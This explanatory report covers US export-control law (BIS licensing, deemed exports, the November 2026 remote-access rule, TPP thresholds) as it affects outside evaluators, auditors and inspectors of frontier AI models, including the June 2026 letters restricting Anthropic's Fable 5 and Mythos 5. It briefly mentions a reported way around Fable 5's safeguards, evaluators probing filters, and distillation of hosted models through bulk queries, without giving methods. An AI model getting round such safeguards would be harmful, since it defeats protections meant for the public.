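# Export Controls on Frontier AI and Access for Independent Evaluators and Auditors

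## How export licences work and what evaluators need to see

Export controls are government rules on what may leave a country, where it may go and who may have it. Most goods need no special permission to cross a border. The controls cover weapons and a much larger class of civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military uses, including advanced computer chips. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, oversees this larger class. BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export licence is BIS's permission to send particular things to a particular recipient for a particular use.

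Independent evaluation of AI models developed separately from export law. Before releasing a new model, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic may let an outside body test whether the model can help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often do this without any law requiring it. Some of the testers are foreign. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a few days to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Export law becomes relevant when a British official tests an American model.

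### One export, step by step

Suppose an American manufacturer has an order for several racks of AI servers from a Malaysian-owned company with a data centre in Johor. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* gives the order in which to work through such a case. Five facts settle it: what the thing is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. (The fifth is there to catch conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.)

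First, the item must be "subject to the EAR". An item can be a commodity, software or technology, where "technology" is roughly the know-how for making or using something. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover nearly every item inside the United States and nearly every item of US origin anywhere in the world. They also cover some foreign-made goods: those with more than a set share of controlled American content (10 or 25 per cent of the value in most cases, zero in some), and certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. They do not cover published software or the results of fundamental research. The Johor servers are plainly subject to the EAR, which gives BIS jurisdiction over them but does not yet mean that the manufacturer needs a licence.

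A service is not an item under the EAR, and BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside the regulations because the provider ships and transmits nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and describes BIS's new rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, as a significant exception to it. The distinction between services and items causes much of the difficulty with AI, because people mostly use frontier models as a service.

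The regulations also define the kinds of movement that count, and they go well beyond shipping:

- An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. The servers leave California for Johor.
- A *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another. The Malaysian company sells some of the servers on to a buyer in Indonesia.
- An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The servers never leave the building in Johor, but the operator starts renting them to a Chinese company that trains models.
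- A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. An engineer in San Francisco shows controlled chip-design files to a visiting colleague from India, and the EAR treat this as an export to India.

"Release" is a broad word here. A foreign person who inspects something and thereby learns controlled technology has received it, and a conversation can have the same effect. (These are the definitions as they stood in August 2026. The November rule amended the same part of the EAR, so anyone who depends on the exact wording should check it.)

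The exporter next classifies the item by looking for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and the computers built around them under 4A090. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99. Exporters may classify their own goods and are responsible for any mistakes, but they can also ask BIS for a classification. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing of chips and some models, gave model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) their own code, 4E091. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November rule has now removed the code. Weights therefore no longer have their own entry, but they may still be subject to the EAR.

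The code and the destination usually determine whether the exporter needs a licence. For most goods, the exporter checks the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons for control in which an X means a licence is required. Advanced chips have their own list of destinations. The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to that list because BIS considers chips sent there more likely to end up elsewhere. Our manufacturer therefore needs a licence. It would not need one under this provision if the buyer were a subsidiary of an American company and the manufacturer reported the sale.

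An export to a harmless destination can still need a licence because of its recipient or use. An *end-use control* is a licence requirement that arises from what someone will do with the item. Under the new November rule for AI, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, added up across the data centre or across several linked ones. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the exporter is expected to keep records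 of how the data centre checks its own customers. If the operator won't supply enough information, the exporter has to treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping anything.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company, without a public rule, by sending it an *is-informed letter*. A well-known example is the June 2026 letter that put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models under export controls, described in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

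A company can export without a licence it would otherwise need if it meets the terms of a *licence exception*, a standing permission in the regulations. The November rule kept an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which serves companies that make advanced computing hardware. It removed two others, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exceptions generally do not override end-use controls or a ban on dealing with a particular person. Licence-free treatment can also change within months. A rule from BIS (2026) granted the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there licence-free access to advanced computing items from 10 July. Four months later, Holland & Knight report, the November rule put a licence requirement on the country, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

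### The application and its conditions

If no exception covers the Johor sale, the manufacturer applies for a licence. Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, the agency has nine days from registering the application to do its first checks and, where it does not decide alone, to refer the case to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. They have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and a department that does not respond in that time counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President.

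BIS must resolve an application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days. But the clock can stop while BIS negotiates conditions with the applicant, waits for another government's assurances, or has officials run a *pre-licence check* to establish who the recipient is and whether the application is truthful. Hard cases are the most likely to need these steps, so the 90-day limit is probably a poor guide to how long they take. If BIS intends to refuse an application, it must tell the applicant the legal basis and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant then has 20 days to respond.

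A licence covers the items, uses and parties described in the application, and BIS can narrow it further with extensive conditions. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. The rule also limits the seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States.

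By default, the licensee, which in our case is the American manufacturer, is responsible for all licence conditions. BIS can also direct a condition at another party, such as the operator in Johor. The manufacturer must then send that party the condition in writing and, if the licence requires it, get a written acknowledgement. Breaching a condition is itself a violation of the EAR. BIS can therefore use a licence to impose duties on a foreign company that didn't apply for it.

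Export licences normally last only four years, and BIS may revise, suspend or revoke them without notice. If an item later becomes free to export without a licence, or qualifies for an exception, any old conditions that would not apply under the new treatment lapse for both the exporter and the foreign recipient. A long-term duty that depends on an export licence could therefore end if BIS relaxes the underlying control, which is a real possibility given how often AI rules changed in 2026.

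### Three kinds of outsider

People who want "independent oversight" of AI companies often have different jobs in mind. An *evaluator* tests what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it behaves. An *auditor* checks whether a company's claims about itself are true, or whether its controls and records meet some standard. In export control, a government *inspector* checks where goods went and who is using them.

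If a company claims its filters stop nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, an evaluator would try to get past the filters. An auditor would check how the company arrived at "nearly all", including which test set it used and whether anyone left out runs with poor results. An export inspector would compare the servers in a data centre with those listed on the licence, and would not assess the claim about the filters.

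One organisation can do more than one of these jobs, and evaluators start auditing as soon as they need to interpret their own results. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI assured METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. The assurance was presumably useful to METR, but it rested on OpenAI's word, and an auditor would have asked to see the internal results.

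What each of them needs differs accordingly:

| Access | What it is for | Who mostly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Finding dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards | Evaluator |
| A version without safeguards | Telling a refusal apart from an inability | Evaluator |
| Internal activations (the model's intermediate calculations) | Finding behaviour that questions and answers miss | Evaluator |
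| Weights, or the ability to retrain them | Estimating what a determined user or a thief could get out of the model | Evaluator |
| Training records | Judging what the model may have learned, and checking the company's account of it | Evaluator and auditor |
| Internal test reports and safeguard records | Checking published claims | Auditor, often evaluator |
| Staff interviews | Learning whether people follow the written procedure | Auditor |
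| Entry to a data centre | Confirming that hardware is where the licence puts it | Inspector, sometimes auditor |

In practice, evaluators often get only the access in the first row. Charnock and colleagues, who sort evaluator access into graded levels, point out that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible questions, so a result depends heavily on their skill at asking. Slightly deeper access helps a lot. Suppose a model would give a dangerous answer once in ten thousand tries. A tester who can only ask questions and read the answers may never see it, but one who can also see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word can estimate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. Retraining the model on chosen data gives a more reliable upper limit on what it can do.

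Evaluators also need time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The UK institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Deeper access is risky, and companies have reason to resist it. A version of the model that never refuses gives an evaluator a tool for a real cyberattack, and the word probabilities that make a test more precise can also reveal details of the model's design. Hardly any of this access requires handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues note that a company can offer even the deepest forms of testing through a controlled interface, with the weights on its own servers, or can have the evaluators come to its premises. Because export law regulates items, the difference between using a model and having a copy of it may matter more than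 anything else in the table.

The inspector has much more leverage than the other two. ECRA authorises the Commerce Department to carry out investigations, pre-licence checks and *post-shipment verifications* abroad, which are visits to check that goods are where they should be. BIS undertakes to respect the host country's laws as far as it can, but if the recipient or its government blocks a pre-licence check, BIS weighs that in deciding the application. A data-centre operator that wants American chips therefore has a strong reason to let inspectors in. An evaluator who wants to see a model's activations usually has no comparable benefit to offer or withhold.

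Evaluators need to know whether export law requires them to get permission and whether it can make a company let them in. On the first question, a foreign tester who reads controlled source code in a San Francisco office has received a deemed export. One who types questions from London may not have received an item, but may still need a licence if BIS has sent the company a letter. On the second, BIS already writes duties into licences and sends inspectors to look at chips, but those powers do not necessarily allow it to send someone to test a model.

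## When giving access to a model counts as an export

Suppose an American AI company wants to work with a researcher in Toronto. It could send her a copy of its model's weights, invite her to San Francisco to read the model's training code, or give her an account so that she can type questions at home and get answers from a server in Oregon. People call all three "access to the model", but the first gives her a working copy, the second some know-how, and the third only text. Export law can cover the first two, but until June 2026 companies generally assumed that it did not cover the third.

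### Sending the weights

Sending a model's weights abroad is the easiest case, because whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the dispute described below, treats access to weights as probably a release of technology. It cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

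For a time, BIS had a specific entry for model weights, classification 4E091, which the AI Diffusion Rule created in January 2025. According to JD Supra, it covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, or steps of arithmetic. An exporter needed a licence to send such weights to any country, and BIS would normally refuse one for destinations outside a short list of allies, according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review. A developer that published its weights for anyone to download needed no licence. Reddie links this odd result to the fact that a model cannot be contained once it is published.

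The rule also covered models that non-US companies trained abroad, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). If a European company used controlled chips in a European data centre to train a model above the threshold, the weights became subject to the EAR, as did any later fine-tuned or compressed versions. Under a licence exception, companies headquartered in the allied countries could receive weights without a licence if they were not located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country and stored the weights in a facility that met certain security guidelines.

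In its January 2025 rule, BIS added a warning for cloud companies that help customers from outside the allied countries train a model covered by 4E091. BIS was concerned that the customer might export the finished weights without a licence, in which case the cloud company would have aided the violation. So BIS was treating computing power as a service that might help someone else to export, while the export itself was still the movement of the weights.

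BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it.

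But a press release can't remove a regulation, so the text stayed on the books for another eighteen months. The National Law Review article pointed out that BIS could have started enforcing it again without notice. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO to decide whether the announcement was itself a rule. The GAO concluded in May 2026 that it was, and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight reports that it also removed the provision on foreign-trained weights.

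Now that the entry is gone, advanced closed weights appear to fall into the residual class, EAR99. If that is right, our company could send its weights to a commercial firm in Toronto without a licence, as long as neither the recipient nor the use triggered a separate control and BIS had not sent a letter forbidding it. BIS can still send such a letter, because one of the provisions it used against Anthropic applies to any item subject to the EAR.

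BIS can also restrict the transfer of weights by setting conditions on sales of the chips used to train them. Under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer weights trained on them. For most closed models, though, the developer's wish to keep its main asset secret is probably a stronger barrier to sharing weights than the remaining regulations.

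### Showing someone technology or source code

A foreign researcher visiting San Francisco can receive a deemed export just by reading a company's code. The EAR treat this as an export to the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also covers organisations incorporated outside the US. If the researcher is Canadian, the company needs a licence to show her its code only if it would need one to send the same code to Canada, and EAR99 material normally would not require one.

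BIS has put some limits on what counts as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a brief look at an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. On that reasoning, giving a technician access to the folder of training code isn't a release if the technician never opens it.

The regulations also distinguish *source code*, which programmers write and read, from *object code*, the version a computer runs, which people can barely understand. Giving a foreign colleague in San Francisco the source code is a deemed export, but giving her the object code is not, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

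It isn't clear which side of that line weights fall on. Like object code, they are run by a machine and nobody can read them directly, but BIS listed them as technology (the E in 4E091). Now that the entry is gone, a company has a better chance of arguing that weights are object code. Rozenshtein's view still seems more likely to prevail, because the weights contain most of what the developer paid for in training. The question matters to American AI companies because their research staff include many foreign nationals.

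### Letting someone query a hosted model

When the researcher stays in Toronto and uses her account, she sends a prompt over the internet and gets text back, without seeing the model's weights or code. BIS considered similar arrangements when companies began to rent out computing power and software online. In an article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown interprets three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, to mean that remote use of cloud software is neither an export nor a deemed export unless technology or source code is transferred.

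The provider sends the customer no item, which is also what mattered in the advice on rented computing power that WilmerHale quotes. If a company in Oregon runs an engineering program for a customer in Toronto, the customer gets the results of the calculation and the program stays in Oregon. Advisory opinions are not regulations, but the cloud industry has relied on these for years and BIS has left them on its website.

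A hosted language model fits the same description, but a rented server carries out the customer's own instructions, while a frontier model's answers can contain expertise that the customer lacks. This gives governments a good reason to want some control over who uses such a model, but it doesn't mean that existing regulations provide that control.

### The letters to Anthropic

Anthropic had two new models in June 2026. Mythos 5 was for selected organisations, and Fable 5 was a version of it for the general public, with added safeguards. Within days of Fable 5's release, officials learned that someone had reported a way around those safeguards.

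On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an is-informed letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence for any "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country), including deemed export or deemed reexport" of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in Business Standard. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

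Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence use, in certain countries. China, Russia and Venezuela are among them.

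Taken literally, the order barred a Canadian customer from asking the models a question and Anthropic's foreign employees in California from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

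Lutnick wrote again on 26 June, having decided that there were now adequate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. According to the passage Reddie quotes, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The exemption expressly included deemed exports, so Commerce was still treating foreign employees' use of the model as an export and had only waived the licence requirement for some of them. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

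On 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had ended, and it restored access the next day. Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 remained restricted. The July article in the National Law Review describes it as still limited to approved American institutions. But Anthropic's statement names both models, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* quotes a company post about a notice from Commerce covering both.

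Lutnick wrote only about approving Fable 5 in the public post that Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces. He didn't contradict Anthropic's account, but he didn't confirm the part about Mythos 5.

Most likely, the licence requirement ended for both models, but Mythos 5 remained available only to a short list of customers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic was working with the government to widen access through Glasswing, the company's programme for approved organisations. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* gives the same account. An organisation in Toronto might still have been unable to get Mythos 5 in July, but that would have been because it was not on Anthropic's list. The government evidently had some influence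 over that list even without a licence requirement.

### Did Commerce have the power?

Commerce's position depends on the claims that the model is an item subject to the EAR and that letting a foreign person use it is an export of that item. Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq describes both claims as novel.

The trouble with the first claim is the definition of technology. Under ECRA, technology is information "necessary for" the development, production or use of some other item, and the EAR use the word "required" instead. A chip-design file qualifies because a manufacturer needs it to make the chip. Lutnick didn't identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. Both models are useful for a great many things, which isn't the same. Mayer Brown also believes that Commerce had never before treated a whole model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.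 (The EAR's definition of technology does contain the word "models", but it has been there since at least 1996.)

Commerce can fairly argue that a model's weights are an item under the export rules. A model consists largely of its weights, they are information that anyone needs in order to run it, and BIS had already put weights on its control list once. Even if a court accepted this argument, it would establish only that the weights are an item. A user with an account never receives them, because they stay on the company's servers.

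On 12 June, 4E091 was still formally in the regulations but was not being enforced, and neither of the two grounds Lutnick cited refers to it. Relying on it would have been little use to him, because it controlled the movement of weights and nobody was accusing Anthropic of sending its weights abroad.

The second claim is harder to defend. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model's technology. The government's best reply is *distillation*, in which a rival laboratory sends a hosted model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival gains some of the original's abilities without ever having had access to the weights. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. Commerce can argue that if enough answers amount to a rough copy of the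 model, a company that sells answers is handing over the model a little at a time.

This seems a good argument for controlling bulk access, but it is a poor fit for the order Lutnick sent, which covered even a lawyer in Montreal asking one question about a contract. The Harvard essay objects on different grounds, by comparing model access to object code. The EAR don't treat the release of object code inside the United States as a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, reverse engineer source code from it, and the mere possibility of distillation should not count for more. That comparison works well for foreign nationals in California but helps less with the researcher in Toronto, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export of software. For her, the better objection is from BIS's old cloud advice, that the company hasn't transmitted the program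 to her in any form.

Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's answers could also count as exports. If a model explains how to make a controlled item, the explanation may itself be controlled technology, and the user has received it. This avoids the argument about release, and for some answers it may well be correct. But it would only justify controlling those answers. A company could comply by blocking certain subjects for certain users while still helping everyone else with ordinary work such as contracts. Lutnick's order named the models, and it applied before anyone had asked for a dangerous answer. At that stage, a user has at most potential access to technology, which BIS has said is not a release.

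Even if both claims succeed, section 744.22 is an awkward basis for a worldwide order because it is about military intelligence in particular countries. Lutnick also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the two models served. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported cyber abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military-intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or use.

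The government would presumably cite the risk of diversion. Anthropic couldn't tell who its users were. An intelligence officer from Beijing could sign up as a Canadian, and the only sure way to block him that evening was to block everyone. Anthropic's own explanation for the worldwide shutdown supports this. The argument is harder to apply to Anthropic's foreign employees, because an employer can find out where its staff come from. For them, Commerce would do better to rely on the ECRA provision, which concerns a technology's importance to national security and doesn't depend on a list of countries. Commerce would still have to show that a technology was involved and that someone had exported it.

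The Harvard essay also raises the exclusion for software that its owner has already distributed widely. Anthropic had kept the software to itself, so this argument makes more sense as a reply to the government's theory than on its own. If letting someone query Fable 5 counts as releasing it to them, then Anthropic had already released it to its customers around the world, and had perhaps published it. A court would have to look closely at what publication requires. The argument would help little with Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

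Other parts of the government have clearer powers over services. The Treasury Department runs US sanctions under a separate statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the use of that statute to restrict "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers. The Treasury's sanctions office also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Commerce can't use the Treasury's broader powers, because its authority comes from ECRA, and ECRA's controls depend on an export.

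Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach for the future: BIS could identify which technical features of a model concern it and publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on its list. Developers would then know in advance which models were affected. This would largely settle whether a model is an item, but BIS would still need to explain why a model is exported when it answers a question.

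### The bill, the lawsuit and other developers

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would fill most of this gap by amending ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown infers from the bill's existence that BIS doesn't already have this power. An unpassed bill is usually weak evidence of that, since legislators also write bills to confirm powers an agency already claims. This bill is somewhat better evidence because, according to WilmerHale, BIS itself had pushed for it, apparently believing it needed the change.

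The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. The bill would not settle everything about hosted models, because someone could still dispute that the model is an item subject to the EAR. But it would let Commerce argue that the researcher in Toronto has remote access to the weights on the server, which is much easier than arguing that she has received them.

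Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued a rule in November that regulates the remote use of computing power under existing law, though WilmerHale doubts whether ECRA supports all of it. The rule can affect hosted models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that it can require a licence when remote computing is used to train or supply models for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. But the rule controls chips, and it doesn't treat letting a foreigner query a model as exporting the model.

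That theory came before a court on 23 June 2026, when Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company with staff in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. In the complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion says it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around it. Legion argued that the directive exceeded what ECRA and the emergency-powers statute allow, and that Fable 5 and its outputs are protected informational materials. It asked the judge to cancel the order and, as The Next Web (2026) reports, signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement.

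Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The government can now argue that the case is moot, and Legion can answer that Commerce could send the same letter again. Legal commentary from the summer describes the filing but no ruling. The case's current status is on the docket for *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, 1:26-cv-02225.

Commerce has not abandoned its theory. Kessler defended the restrictions before Congress in July on national security grounds, and MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* reports that he presented them as a step towards industry-wide standards. The theory may be effective without ever being tested in court, because a company that fights the government over a letter loses its product while the case goes on. Anthropic chose to negotiate.

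OpenAI's experience in June 2026 suggests that other developers understood this. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and called this a short-term step. It also reportedly agreed to let the government approve certain customers. There is no public sign that a licence requirement prompted these steps. Such cooperation was formally voluntary, since an executive order of 2 June had set up a government review of new models before release and expressly said that it did not create mandatory licensing. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic came ten days after that order.

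Outsiders cannot easily tell whether BIS has since written to another AI developer, because is-informed letters are private. The National Law Review article lists one that Nvidia received in April 2025 about its chip sales to China, and the only public record of that letter is Nvidia's filing to investors. The Anthropic letter became public because two products disappeared overnight, but a letter about a model that nobody outside the company had used yet might never become public.

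## Services supplied with licensed chips and models

The company in Johor that ordered the AI servers will also need engineers to install and repair them, and the manufacturer will send out software updates for years. Once the servers are running, the company will rent out computing power, host models for customers, and perhaps *fine-tune* them, which means training a finished model further on a customer's data. Some customers may also want an outsider to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

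These services are not items under the EAR, but governments still control many of them. They restrict the know-how that goes with controlled equipment and what their own citizens and companies may help with. Since November, BIS has also required a licence for some rentals of computing power, which it treats as a use of the chips. US arms rules and EU law can require a separate licence for technical assistance even if no item moves.

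### Know-how that comes with the equipment

When the manufacturer's engineers install the servers, they have to explain to the operator's staff how to connect the racks, what to do when the cooling fails, and so on. If any of this is controlled technology, telling the staff is an export. A licence to export a server would be of little use if nobody could explain how to operate it, so section 740.13(a) of the EAR contains a licence exception for *operation technology*. This is the minimum technology necessary to install, operate, maintain or repair lawfully exported equipment or software, and it can go wherever the equipment or software has lawfully gone. The General Technology Note, which governs the technology entries on the Commerce Control List, refers to the same exception and the same minimum.

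The minimum excludes all technology for developing or producing the equipment, and includes technology for using it only as far as the customer needs it for safe and efficient use. Any operating software must be in object code. The manufacturer can therefore teach the Johor staff to replace a failed board and check the new one, but it can't rely on the exception to show them how the chip's circuits are laid out, even if that would help them find faults faster.

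A lot of everyday support doesn't need the exception. Published manuals are outside the EAR. Where an entry on the control list covers technology for the "use" of equipment, BIS has long taken "use" to mean all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. A guide that explains only installation usually doesn't meet that definition and is more likely to be EAR99. Physical work isn't an item, so if a technician flies to Johor and replaces a part without explaining anything, only the part needs to comply with the EAR.

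Section 740.13(c) separately allows software updates that only correct errors, as long as they go to the same recipient as the original software and don't extend what it can do. A patch that stops servers from crashing qualifies, but one that unlocks faster connections between chips does not. Most updates to AI models would fail this test, because developers usually release a new version to make the model more capable. But if closed weights are now EAR99, a developer can send an update to most places without a license exception.

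BIS has closed most licence exceptions to advanced chips, and to their associated software and technology, bound for restricted destinations. The provisions for operation technology and error fixes have been among the few it left open. National Law Review reports that most exceptions are unavailable for Malaysia and the four other countries BIS added in November, but that several specified ones still apply in some circumstances. An exporter to those countries should check whether the provision for operation technology is one of them.

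The new computing-power control covers associated technology as well as chips, and BIS allows no exceptions for data centres covered by the control unless it says otherwise. Sending a repair procedure to such a data centre may need a licence if the procedure is controlled technology. The manufacturer's safest course is to describe its planned support when it applies to export the servers.

### What Americans may not help with

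Section 744.6 of the EAR controls what people do and can apply even when no American item is involved. It covers "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law (with their foreign branches) and anyone physically in the United States. They need a licence to support foreign nuclear, chemical, biological or missile weapons programmes, or military intelligence in certain countries. Support includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist one of these purposes.

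An American freelance engineer living in Singapore would need a licence to fine-tune a Chinese model on foreign-made chips so that it can sort intercepted messages for Chinese military intelligence. She would need it because she is American and because of what the work is for. A Singaporean colleague doing the same work would not need one under this section.

A licence to ship servers would not cover support provided by a US person, because the Export Administration Regulations' rules on applications (August 2026 text on CustomsMobile) treat such support as a separate kind of application.

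On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS published a statement on how these controls could apply to training AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS warned that exporters might need a licence to send chips to a cloud provider that would do such training, and that a provider might need one to start such training on chips it already had. It warned that US persons might also need a licence to help with the training.

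In each case, the licence requirement depended on knowledge that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An American could still help a Chinese retailer train a shopping assistant. A general-purpose model is a harder case because both the retailer and an intelligence service might use it. "Knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so an American who avoided asking about a suspicious client would be taking a risk. But the mere possibility that an intelligence service will someday use the model should not be enough to trigger the requirement.

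### Rented computing power

After the May 2025 statement, a Chinese company with no evident military connection could still rent chips that it wasn't allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as sales to China became harder. Since October 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send such chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. But BIS had not expressly said that this covered chips whose computing power a Chinese company would only rent. According to BIS (2026), the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries.

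The rule controls data centres through section 744.24 of the EAR. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP provided to or for companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country (*covered companies*).

On WilmerHale's reading, BIS counts only the access that covered companies receive towards the threshold, so an enormous data centre could rent them a few hundred chips without crossing it. Several unrelated Chinese customers might together cross it, even if none did so alone.

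The calculation for a single chip is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, and the bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. Nvidia's figure for the H100, a widely used AI chip, is about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. This already counts multiplications and additions separately, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros. The EAR use the lower one.)

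Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips. At 15,832 per H100, 757 chips total 11,984,824, just below the 12,000,000 threshold, and 758 total 12,000,656, just above it. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so 94 servers fall below the threshold and 95 exceed it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750 chips, which is close enough for most purposes.

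Reaching the threshold takes much less equipment with newer hardware. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips are enough, or five racks of the GB200 system, which holds 72 of them per rack. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. That figure limited shipments, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests BIS has chosen a low threshold. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100 and would together come to about 2.7 times the new threshold.

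TPP measures speed, so it is a rough guide to how much computing a customer does. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year can do far more training than one that rents 760 for a week, but only the second rental exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

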